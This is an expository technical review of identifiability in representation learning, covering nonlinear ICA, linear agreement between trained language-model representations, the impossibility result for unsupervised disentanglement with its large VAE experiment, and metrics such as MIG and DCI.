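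Labels such as an object's class or an experimental condition can replace the segments. As Jiang (2026) summarises in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, sufficiently varied labels or segments identify the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

| Extra information | What it has to provide | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Time segments | Each source changes between segments in its own way | Single variables |
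| Labels | Each source changes between classes in its own way | Single variables |
| Paired views | Two observations share some variables and differ in others | The shared block, or single variables if the sources are independent and the views differ enough |
| Interventions | Someone changes chosen variables | Single variables if the interventions separate them, otherwise mixtures of related variables |
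| Limits on the mixing function | Only some kinds of mixing are possible | Single variables or blocks, depending on the limit |

A simple limit on the mixing function suits the microphones well. If the voices add up linearly in the air and each microphone then distorts only its own total, each source can be recovered separately under fairly mild conditions. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that some results based on interventions recover every variable separately, while others leave a variable mixed with its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes) or with its neighbours in the causal graph. Interventions also require some control over the process that generates the data, which is impossible for a recording that already exists.

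### Why a block leaves its own division open

Paired views show most clearly what it means to recover a block. Suppose each pair of images shows the coloured dot in one position but in two different colours. A learner can look for a code that is the same for both images and keeps as much information as possible. The coordinates (x, y) meet both requirements, but so do the rotated coordinates (u, v) and any other invertible function of position, since each is the same in both images and loses no information about position. The learner can therefore use the pairs to separate position from colour, but not to determine how to divide position into two coordinates.

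Different pairs would give different blocks. If some pairs kept x fixed and changed both y and the colour, the learner could isolate x as well. The block boundaries therefore depend on which changes someone chose, or happened, to record. Zheng, Feng and colleagues make the choice explicit by aiming to recover only the variables relevant to a task. They prove that a learner which penalises unnecessary links between variables and tasks can separate the relevant variables from the others without recovering every variable. A robot picking up a cup, for example, needs the cup's position and the gripper's but not the lighting, which could be relevant to a different task.

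Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, divide the variables by their effects on the observations, without using how often their values occur together. Under their strictest criterion, two factors are independent if no pixel responds to small changes in both. Two dots that never overlap meet this criterion, even if they are always close together. The weaker criteria allow shared pixels. One requires only that neither factor's set of pixels contains the other's. Another requires that the table of effects have fewer non-zero entries under the true division than under any division that mixes the factors.

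For each criterion, they prove that the true factors can be recovered up to order and an invertible transformation within each block, provided that each factor is irreducible, meaning the criterion can't split it further. An example with three separate dots shows why they need this condition. Suppose the first two dots are defined as one factor and the third as another. A learner with two slots could instead put the first dot in one slot and the other two in the second, and both divisions satisfy the criterion. Treating each dot as its own factor removes the ambiguity. A learner with too few slots will then put one or more whole factors in each slot.

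A single dot can't be split further in this way, because moving it sideways, moving it upwards and changing its colour all affect many of the same pixels. The strictest criterion therefore recovers each dot as a block of five variables, without separating position from colour or x from y. The result also depends on the format of the data. If the images were stored as a sum of waves instead of pixels, moving any dot would change nearly every number, so the dots would no longer be independent. Matthes and colleagues accept that there is no universal notion of mechanistic independence comparable to statistical independence, and that directly optimising the sparsity criterion is impractical.

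### Symmetry breaking and coarser recovery

Wu removes the need for labels by making stronger assumptions about the model. The hidden variables form several Gaussian clusters, and the cluster each observation came from is unknown. The decoder is piecewise linear, as in ReLU networks, and has as many outputs as inputs. A single Gaussian cluster has the rotational symmetry that prevents ICA from recovering the sources. A mixture of differently shaped clusters usually has no such symmetry, so rotating it would change the distribution.

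Wu proves that the data determine the decoder and the hidden distribution up to one linear map and a shift, provided that no linear change of coordinates, with or without a shift, maps the mixture onto itself and that further conditions hold on the boundaries between the decoder's pieces. Two clusters are generally enough, whereas the earlier methods need more than 2d labelled classes. But the linear map can still mix all the variables together. To recover individual variables, Wu must also assume that they are independent within each cluster and that the clusters' variances differ suitably.

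Even when the mixing is almost unrestricted, the data may still determine each factor coarsely. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the density of the factors jumps at certain values. Suppose the drawing program places dots twice as densely to the left of the line x = 20 as to the right, and twice as densely above the line y = 40 as below it. A smooth distortion can bend these lines but cannot erase the jumps or create new ones. A learner that finds a code in which the jumps lie along lines parallel to the axes can tell which side of each line a dot is on, up to swapping the axes or reversing them.

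In general, the method recovers only how many thresholds a factor has passed:

Q(z; T) = number of thresholds in T that are no greater than z

The dot's position between two thresholds remains undetermined. The factors may be correlated, which is an advantage over ICA, but the jumps must form a complete grid, with each line running across the whole range of the other factors. Many natural quantities vary too smoothly to form such a grid. Where the condition holds, the data determine the rotation of the axes and a coarse scale along each one, and the modeller chooses any finer scale.

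Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, look instead at which observations each hidden variable affects. For example, suppose two adjoining rooms each contain several microphones. All of them pick up a siren outside, and each group also picks up the conversation in its own room. Under the theory, the siren can be separated from the conversations, and the conversations from each other, without assuming that the sounds are independent or mix linearly. Two speakers in one room stay mixed if every microphone there picks up both. Microphones that pick up only one of them can separate them, and with enough variety of this kind, every variable becomes identifiable. The learner also has to prefer models with few links between hidden variables and observations.

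### Language models agree up to a linear map

Language models raise the question of agreement between training runs in a form that has an exact answer. A model such as GPT reads a text x, computes a list of numbers η(x) in its last hidden layer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Each token y has its own vector t(y), and the log-probability is

log q(y|x) = η(x)·t(y) − A(x)

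where A(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nelson and colleagues restate a theorem that Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published in 2021: if two such models give the same probabilities for every text, their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

The proof is short. Subtracting the log-probability of a reference token y₀ removes A(x) and leaves η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)). Both models must agree on this number for every token. If η(x) has D coordinates, choose D tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, and write these vectors as the rows of a matrix T in the first model and T′ in the second. Then Tη(x) = T′η′(x), so

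η(x) = T⁻¹T′η′(x)

and the matrix T⁻¹T′ is the same for every text. The theorem can't be strengthened without further assumptions, because applying any invertible matrix to η and compensating in the token vectors leaves every probability unchanged. A linear probe that works on one model will work on the other after translation, but the individual coordinates may have nothing in common.

Separately trained models never agree exactly. According to Nelson and colleagues, Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that two models can be close in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between probability distributions, while their representations differ substantially. This can happen with rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the token adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence. But the log-probabilities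 differ by 13.8, and the proof recovers the representation from log-probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter distance for which close outputs do imply similar representations. Training rewards good average predictions, so good training results are not enough to establish that two models represent text in the same way.

Roeder's theorem covers only the layer that the model uses directly to calculate its probabilities. In March 2026 Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers by splitting the network into an encoder f, which produces the representation, and the remaining layers g. If two copies of the network give the same output, then g∘f = g′∘f′, so the map g⁻¹∘g′ turns the second copy's representation into the first's. If both g and g′ roughly preserve distances between nearby points, so does this combined map. A map that preserves distances exactly is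 a rotation, perhaps with a reflection or a shift, and a map that nearly preserves them must be close to such a map.

If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the mismatch after the best rotation is at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the trained model. The bound weakens quickly. With L = 0.01 the square root is already 0.14, and with L = 0.1 it is 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in real networks. They could control it in small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they compared 60 pairs and excluded 11 that had trained badly. The pairs agreed more closely as the distortion fell, as the theorem predicts, even though the networks reconstructed the digits imperfectly.

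### How much ambiguity ICA removes in trained networks

Independent component analysis (ICA) was designed to resolve the ambiguity that remains when two copies of a representation differ by a rotation or another linear map. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two representations nearly agree up to a linear map, whitening each one and applying ICA makes them nearly agree up to the order and sign of their components, provided ICA has a well-defined solution for those representations. The error grows by a factor that depends on the data.

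They tested this on pairs of trained networks: two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, and two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18. For the rotation and the linear map, they fitted one network's representations to the other's on the same inputs. For ICA, they processed each network separately and then matched only the order and signs of the results. The table gives the average mismatch as a fraction of the width of the representation space. The last column shows ICA's improvement as a share of the fitted rotation's improvement.

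| Pair | Reordering only | ICA | Fitted rotation | Fitted linear map | ICA's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

ICA reduced the mismatch in every pair but left much of it in place. The results are weakest for the language model, Pythia. Even the best linear map left a mismatch of 0.131, about three times the figure for the masked autoencoders, though Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment excellent. ICA barely improved on reordering. They also measured the mismatch on the same data they used to fit the maps, which favours the linear map because it has the most parameters. They tested Pythia only at its last hidden layer, where Roeder's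 theorem already applied, although the new theorem covers the intermediate layers of language models.

### From agreement to the true factors

Nelson and colleagues need further assumptions to show that a network has found the factors that generated the data. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into data must be smooth, invertible and nearly distance-preserving. The network must also reconstruct the data perfectly, using a decoder that nearly preserves distances. The representation is then close to a rotation of the true factors, and independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotation.

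The distance condition is reasonable for some simple images. When a white square slides sideways by a small amount, a strip of pixels turns white at one edge and an equal strip turns black at the other. The number of changed pixels is the same wherever the square starts, so equal steps in position give equal changes in the image. The condition fails if the square can also grow, because shifting a large square changes more pixels than shifting a small one. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, the paper's calculation allows distances to vary by a factor of 2. The square root in the error bound is then 1.7, about twelve times its value at 1% distortion, so the bound guarantees little.

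The method did better in practice than the bound would suggest. On four image datasets with known factors, Nelson and colleagues measured modularity, the extent to which each coordinate encodes only one true factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary autoencoders averaged 0.39, the same kind of network with ICA averaged 0.65, and a β-VAE averaged 0.59. The gain varied widely, and on real photographs of a robot arm ICA raised modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, below the 0.51 of another specialised model. A network restricted to discrete values in each coordinate reached 0.95 on simple coloured shapes, compared with 0.78 for ICA. All these scores are best cases, because the researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings.

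Their largest experiment had no known factors to compare with. They applied ICA to the representation from a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, then trained classifiers to tell cells with a disrupted gene from untreated ones. They tested the classifiers on batches of cells not used in training. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random disrupted sample above a random untreated one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the gene MTOR, the original representation scored 0.663, whitening raised the score to 0.690, and adding ICA raised it to 0.705. Whitening followed by a random rotation scored 0.679.

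The random rotation is the most informative comparison because it contains the same information as the ICA version, with different axes. ICA beat it for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04. The classifiers were decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so unlike a linear probe, they are sensitive to the choice of axes. The result is good evidence that the ICA axes are useful for this kind of classifier, but better classification can't show whether those axes match separate biological processes.

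### Do different models converge?

All the theorems about agreement compare copies of one kind of model trained on the same data. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis also covers networks with different designs, trained on different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues have questioned the measurements behind it, and Landau and Keren have questioned the interpretation. Identifiability theory doesn't yet explain why such networks would converge. Nelson and colleagues point out that existing results make different assumptions about the data for different models, so they can't be combined into a prediction that the models will agree. A linear map aligned two of their masked autoencoders of different sizes to within 0.05, but those networks shared a design and a dataset. Even agreement among much more varied networks could reflect a bias that they all share.

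## Fourteen thousand image models trained without labels

The guarantee that lets linear ICA separate voices does not cover images, because images usually depend on their factors nonlinearly. In the late 2010s many researchers still hoped that VAEs could find the factors of images without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) cast doubt on that hope with a theorem and an experiment that trained 12,000 models on seven datasets. The 2020 journal version, *A Sober Look*, added photographs of a robot arm as an eighth dataset and brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

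### How a VAE learns, and how its variants push for independence

For each image x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. Training adds random noise of size σ to each mean, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the noisy code z. The network maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the reconstruction is accurate. In the second term, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q(z|x), the distribution of noisy codes for image x, and the prior p(z), a fixed distribution, normally of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE usually has a larger β.

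For a single coordinate, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero penalty and carries no information. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for some image, the penalty is 2.3. The network therefore uses a coordinate only if it improves reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty, and raising β tends to switch coordinates off and blur the images.

Averaged over the dataset, the penalty has two parts:

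average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

One part of the penalty, I(x; z), is the amount of information the code carries about the image. The other part compares q(z), the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, with the prior. This part pushes the learned coordinates towards independence because the prior's coordinates are independent. A β-VAE puts more weight on both parts, so it also penalises information that the decoder needs. Some later variants penalise only the total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏q(zⱼ)), which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Locatello and colleagues compared six methods.

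| Method | Change to the ordinary VAE | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the whole penalty by β | 1 to 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Holds the penalty near a target that rises during training | Final target of 5 to 100 |
| FactorVAE | Penalises total correlation, estimated by a second network | 10 to 100 |
| β-TCVAE | Penalises total correlation, estimated from samples | 1 to 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the means towards zero correlation and variance 1 | 1 to 50 |
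| DIP-VAE-II | Does the same to the noisy codes | 1 to 50 |

Independence alone can't choose the axes, since codes that match the Gaussian prior still match it after any rotation.

### Two sets of factors for the same images

The impossibility theorem extends this problem to independent factors with any continuous distribution. If z contains at least two such factors, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. The proof builds such a map with the same construction used to show that ICA fails on distorted recordings.

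Suppose a program chooses a dot's horizontal position and brightness independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1. One dot has position 0.50 and brightness 0.84. The inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function Φ converts each uniform factor to a Gaussian one, which turns this dot's values into (0, 0.99). Rotating this point by 45 degrees gives (−0.70, 0.70), and applying Φ to each number gives (0.24, 0.76).

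The three steps don't change the distribution. Φ⁻¹ turns two independent uniform variables into two independent Gaussians, the rotation leaves the round Gaussian cloud unchanged, and Φ makes the variables uniform again. But each new coordinate depends on both old ones. If the dot moves from 0.50 to 0.84 and keeps its brightness, both new coordinates change, from (0.24, 0.76) to (0.50, 0.92).

A second program could draw the new coordinates at random, reverse the three steps to get a position and a brightness, and paint the dot. It would produce the same images as the first program, with the same frequencies. An encoder that is disentangled with respect to one program's factors is entangled with respect to the other's, and it is impossible to tell from the images which program made them. For factors that are not uniform, the proof first uses each factor's cumulative distribution to make it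 uniform, then converts it back at the end.

The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to recover the true factors from unlabelled images alone for every process that could have generated the images. Collecting more images doesn't help. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier becomes as accurate as possible given unlimited labelled data.

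The theorem does not rule out success on real images. The second program has to undo a curved transformation before drawing an image, so a learner that favours simple decoders might settle on the first program's factors. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs inductive biases in both the method and the data, so that the method favours one solution and that solution is the true one for the data. The theorem also does not prevent separate training runs from agreeing with one another, and it no longer applies if the training data include labels or indicate that certain images share a factor.

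### What the trained models showed

The experiment tested whether the inductive biases of existing methods were good enough in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained each of the six methods at six strengths, with 50 random seeds, on eight datasets, for a total of 14,400 models. Every model used the same convolutional network with ten coordinates, so differences in architecture could not affect the comparison. Four datasets were versions of dSprites, which consists of simple flat shapes that vary in position, size, orientation and type. The versions differed in colour, noise and background, and one placed the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The other four datasets showed cars, toys, coloured objects in a room, and the robot arm.

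The methods mostly succeeded in making the noisy codes uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and for several methods a stronger penalty made the means more correlated. Noise can hide such a correlation. If two means each vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 and have a correlation of 0.9, adding independent noise with variance 1 to each reduces the correlation to about 0.01. DIP-VAE-I avoided the problem because it penalises correlations between the means directly.

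The choice of method mattered less than the methods' developers had hoped. The researchers scored every model with several measures of disentanglement, which don't always agree, and calculated how much of the variance in the scores they could predict. The method alone explained 37% on average, and the method together with its strength explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a good run with poor settings often beat a bad run with good ones. The results varied widely between datasets. On one measure, the method explained 90% of the variance for shapes on *The Scream* but 1% for cars. The 90% may partly reflect AnnealedVAE's poor performance on *The Scream*.

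Such variation would be tolerable if users could pick out the good runs without labels. The researchers found no regularization strength that worked well in every setting. Quantities available during training, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores either. The researchers then took the method and strength that scored best in one setting, used them in another, and counted how often this did at least as well as a random choice.

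| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different measure | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so 52.7% is close to chance. The 81.9% is little help to someone without labels, because calculating the scores requires the dataset's true factors. Good settings did carry over from the original dSprites to the coloured version, but this only helps narrow down the settings and can't separate good seeds from bad ones.

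### Were the disentangled models more useful?

Advocates of disentanglement had expected it to help with later tasks, especially by reducing the need for labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers with between 10 and 10,000 examples to predict each true factor from the representation. They used logistic regression, which combines all the coordinates linearly, and collections of decision trees.

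Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate classifiers on the dSprites datasets and, to some extent, on the coloured objects. On other datasets, such as the cars, the relation was weak or absent. Even where it was strong, the results did not show whether disentanglement caused the improvement, because some scores may also reflect how much information the representation contains.

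To test whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed, the study divided each classifier's accuracy with 100 examples by its accuracy with 10,000. A higher ratio should mean that the classifier needs fewer examples, but the ratio did not reliably rise with disentanglement. The measure is also crude, because a representation with almost no information gives equally poor accuracy at both sizes, which puts the ratio near 1. Some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios on *The Scream* for this reason. The clearest gain was for decision trees on the coloured objects, which is expected because decision trees are sensitive to the choice of axes.

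These negative results cover only one simple task, and few of the models were well disentangled. The researchers cite work by van Steenkiste and colleagues in which disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed for visual reasoning puzzles, which require comparing separate factors across several images. The experiment also provides little evidence about natural photographs, because most of the images were synthetic, with a few independent factors that took evenly distributed values.

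### Why the axes often line up with the factors anyway

Some of the 14,400 models were well disentangled, even though the idealised objective does not favour one rotation over another. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018), Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius traced the preference to a shortcut in implementing VAEs. Programmers give each coordinate of the latent code its own independent noise because this is easier to compute. The objective would be the same for every rotation if the noise could be correlated across coordinates, but making it independent breaks that symmetry.

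In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, a linear decoder turns two coordinates into three outputs, and the first coordinate has much more effect on the outputs than the second. Noise with variances σ₁² and σ₂² adds an expected error of

50σ₁² + 3σ₂²

to the reconstruction. For coordinates in use, the KL penalty roughly fixes the product σ₁σ₂, so the network can make one coordinate more precise only by making the other less so. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5, which the network achieves by giving the first coordinate much less noise. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, and adjusting the decoder to match, changes the error to 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂², and the smallest possible value to 52.4. The network therefore has a strong reason to avoid the rotated code.

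The preference disappears if the coordinates affect the output equally and in perpendicular directions. For example, if the error is 10σ₁² + 10σ₂², the minimum is 20 for every rotation. The round blob that Burgess and colleagues studied roughly meets these conditions.

In general, the error is smallest when changes to different coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. This resembles running principal component analysis separately around each image. The resulting directions often match the factors in the standard datasets because those factors have effects of different sizes. For instance, moving a shape typically changes more pixels than resizing it, as *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) points out. The explanation also fits *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020), which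 found that models selected for agreement between runs separated only the factors with the largest effects on the images.

Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by allowing correlated noise. On dSprites, this reduced the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder with no noise.

### Small changes to the images that break the alignment

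If a VAE finds the true factors because they happen to match local principal components, changing those components should make it miss the factors, even if the factors stay the same. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* by adding a faint pattern to every image. They took the most and the least disentangled models from several training runs, then trained another network to create patterns that made the entangled code better for reconstruction and the disentangled code worse. Each pattern depended only on the image's true factors, and no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, the dataset of coloured objects in a room.

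The table gives Shapes3D results averaged over ten seeds. The score is the mutual information gap, which is high when one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size.

| Method | Original images | Added pattern | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
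| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Slow-VAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Permutation contrastive learning | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The pattern greatly lowered every VAE's score, but random noise did not. Permutation contrastive learning, a form of nonlinear ICA that uses the order of images in time and is not a VAE, was unaffected. The Slow-VAE result is the most surprising because Slow-VAE also uses time and its factors are provably identifiable under its assumptions, yet it still depended on the local structure of the images. Even when the data provably contain enough information to identify the factors, a trained network may not use it.

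The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because random noise alone reduced the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, while the pattern reduced it to 0.07. The patterns were also designed to cause failure, so they do not show how often ordinary images would cause it. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data share the convenient structure of the benchmark datasets.

### A theorem for when a VAE succeeds

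The most recent theory gives exact conditions for the alignment. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, revised in April 2026, starts from the noise covariance Σ that is best for a given image when the decoder's output has variance s²:

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here d(z) is the decoder's output, J contains its first derivatives with respect to the coordinates, and H contains its second derivatives. A VAE with independent noise has a diagonal Σ, so it can reach this optimum only if the average on the right is also diagonal. Training therefore favours decoders for which this average is approximately diagonal.

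Allen defines a model as disentangled when its output distribution splits into independent parts, one for each coordinate, and proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. First, changes to different coordinates move the output in perpendicular directions. Second, the size of each coordinate's effect does not depend on the other coordinates. If the true process and the learned decoder both meet these conditions and produce the same output distribution, and a further condition rules out ties between directions, the learned factors match the true ones up to order and sign.

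This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows any generating process. Rotating the factors usually violates the condition about perpendicular directions, which rules out the rotated alternative. But many simple images violate the other condition. In the earlier example of a square that moves and grows, the effect of position depends on size, so the result with these two conditions does not cover it.

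The theory also helps explain why the results varied so much between runs. Independent noise encourages the two conditions only on average, and only for codes close to those of the training images. A larger β increases the noise, which extends this effect over wider and more overlapping regions. In Allen's experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated. Starting with β = 1 and reducing it to 0.001 during training gave both sharp images and good disentanglement.

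This theory's definition of a true factor is open to dispute. Suppose a program has two independent Gaussian controls that affect the image linearly, but in directions that are not perpendicular. A linear VAE finds the principal components of the images instead of the two controls. Allen regards this as success, since the original controls cannot be determined from the distribution of images. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the images, but a user who wants to recover the controls still needs other information.

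### What pairs of images and a few labels add

Pairs of images that share some factors can supply that information. Pairs that always keep a dot's position and change its colour can't separate x from y, as the previous section explained, but more varied pairs can. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that the learner does not need to know which factors each pair shares. Knowing how many changed is enough if the factors are independent and continuous, the images depend on them through a smooth invertible function, and the pairs are varied enough. For every factor, there must be two kinds of pair whose shared factors overlap only in that one. With x, y and brightness, for example, pairs that share x and brightness and pairs that share x and y together isolate x. Each factor is then identifiable up to its place in the list and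 a separate transformation of its values.

With pairs from the pen plotter described earlier, the same theorem would identify u and v.

Their practical method, Ada-GVAE, doesn't require the number of changed factors either. It encodes both images and measures the distance between the two codes on each coordinate. It then sets a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest distances, treats the coordinates below it as shared, and replaces their values in both codes with an average. If the distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, so the first two coordinates are shared. The network is then trained much like a β-VAE. In an experiment with 15,000 models on five datasets, the researchers could reliably learn disentangled representations without using labels even to choose between models. The representations were also useful for abstract reasoning, for fairness, and for prediction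 when the distribution of images changed.

According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), training on pairs that share a chosen factor guarantees consistency, meaning that the factor's coordinates stay fixed whenever the factor does. Training on pairs that differ only in that factor guarantees restrictiveness, meaning that changing the factor changes only its own coordinates.

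For *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained 52,000 models on four datasets and found that 100 labelled images, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, were enough to identify good models. Selection still worked when they grouped each factor's values into at most five bins, or gave each label a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors worked less well, so they recommend labelling more factors coarsely over labelling fewer precisely. Using the 100 labels in training as well gave better disentanglement and better results on later tasks than using them only to choose between finished models.

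Labels of this kind require someone who can recognise the factors. That is easy for the colour of a wall but much harder for gene sequences or proteins, where Allen says unsupervised disentanglement would be valuable.

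## Scoring a representation when the true factors are known

To see what a VAE has learned, researchers often change one coordinate of its code at a time and watch how the decoded image changes. Locatello and colleagues did this for two of their 14,000 models, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, both trained on the coloured objects of Shapes3D. The two looked about equally disentangled, with the DIP-VAE-I if anything looking better, because the object's shape changed slightly along one of the FactorVAE's coordinates. Yet the FactorVAE scored higher on one standard measure, the mutual information gap (MIG), with 0.66 against 0.33, and lower on another, DCI disentanglement, with 0.77 against 0.94.

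Both measures compare a model's coordinates with the true factors, but they count different faults. Both also depend on how finely someone divided the factors before scoring.

### What each score rewards

MIG starts from mutual information, which *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) describes as how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z|c)

Here H is entropy. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a factor with four has 2 bits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed finding the two coordinates that carry the most information about each factor zₖ, and averaging the gap between them over all K factors:

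MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best; zₖ) − I(second best; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

Subtracting the second-best coordinate lowers the score of a rotated code. If a model stores a dot's position as u and v, both are equally informative about x, so the gap for x is 0. The subtraction also lowers the score if a second coordinate repeats information from the best one.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced in 2018. As Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, explain, the first step is to train a probe that predicts every factor from the code. The probe yields a table of importances Rᵢⱼ, the share of coordinate i in predicting factor j, and the shares for each factor add up to 1. Disentanglement takes one coordinate at a time. It rescales that coordinate's importances so that they add up to 1, writes them as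 Pᵢⱼ, and calculates

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

This is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all K. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important coordinates. Completeness takes one factor at a time, in a code with L coordinates:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ

This is 1 if a single coordinate does all the work of predicting the factor. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's error.

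MIG is therefore closer to completeness than to disentanglement, as Locatello and colleagues point out. It falls when two coordinates encode the same factor, but not when one coordinate encodes two factors. Three of the FactorVAE's coordinates mixed factors to some degree, which lowers DCI disentanglement but doesn't necessarily lower MIG. The DIP-VAE-I's scores are what we would expect if its coordinates were purer but some factors were spread over several of them.

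The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a coordinate of its own and averages the correlations for the best pairing π:

MCC = (1/K) max_π Σⱼ |Corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) ignores the factors' order and sign, and a version that uses rank correlations also ignores any stretching that keeps the values in order. In a survey of 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a probe, usually linear, can explain.

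| Score | Reaches 1 when | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | One coordinate determines each factor and no other is informative about it | One coordinate holds several factors |
| DCI disentanglement | Each coordinate helps to predict only one factor | Several coordinates share one factor |
| DCI completeness | One coordinate does all the predicting of each factor | One coordinate holds several factors |
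| MCC | Each factor correlates perfectly with its own coordinate | The code leaves some factors out |
| R² | The probe recovers every factor | Every coordinate mixes several factors |

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which share their names with training methods, hold one factor fixed across a batch of images and test whether a classifier can identify that factor from the codes. Most of the scores that Locatello and colleagues compared ranked models similarly on dSprites, but they agreed less on other datasets.

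Scores also depend on how they are calculated. Chen and colleagues computed MIG from the noisy codes of a VAE, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both versions and finds, as expected, that the noise lowers the score. Locatello and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring the link between coordinates and factors. In one model, object colour and size appeared the most entangled when they used importances from decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour did when they used mutual information. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally applied to both measures. They also found that scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100.

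### One code, two lists of factors

Suppose a program draws a square or a circle in one of the four corners of an image. Horizontal position, vertical position and shape are independent, and each has two equally likely values. A model stores them in three coordinates, one per factor.

If the list has three factors, each coordinate carries 1 bit about its own factor and nothing about the others. Every gap is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, so MIG is 1. Now suppose someone lists position as a single factor with four values, leaving the representation unchanged. Position's entropy is 2 bits, and the horizontal and vertical coordinates each carry 1 bit about it, so its gap is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The gap for shape is still 1, so MIG falls to 0.5. DCI disentanglement stays at 1, because each coordinate still helps to predict only one of the listed factors. Completeness falls, because two coordinates now help to predict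 position. If they contribute equally, position's completeness is 1 − log₃2 = 0.37, and averaging this with shape's 1 gives 0.68.

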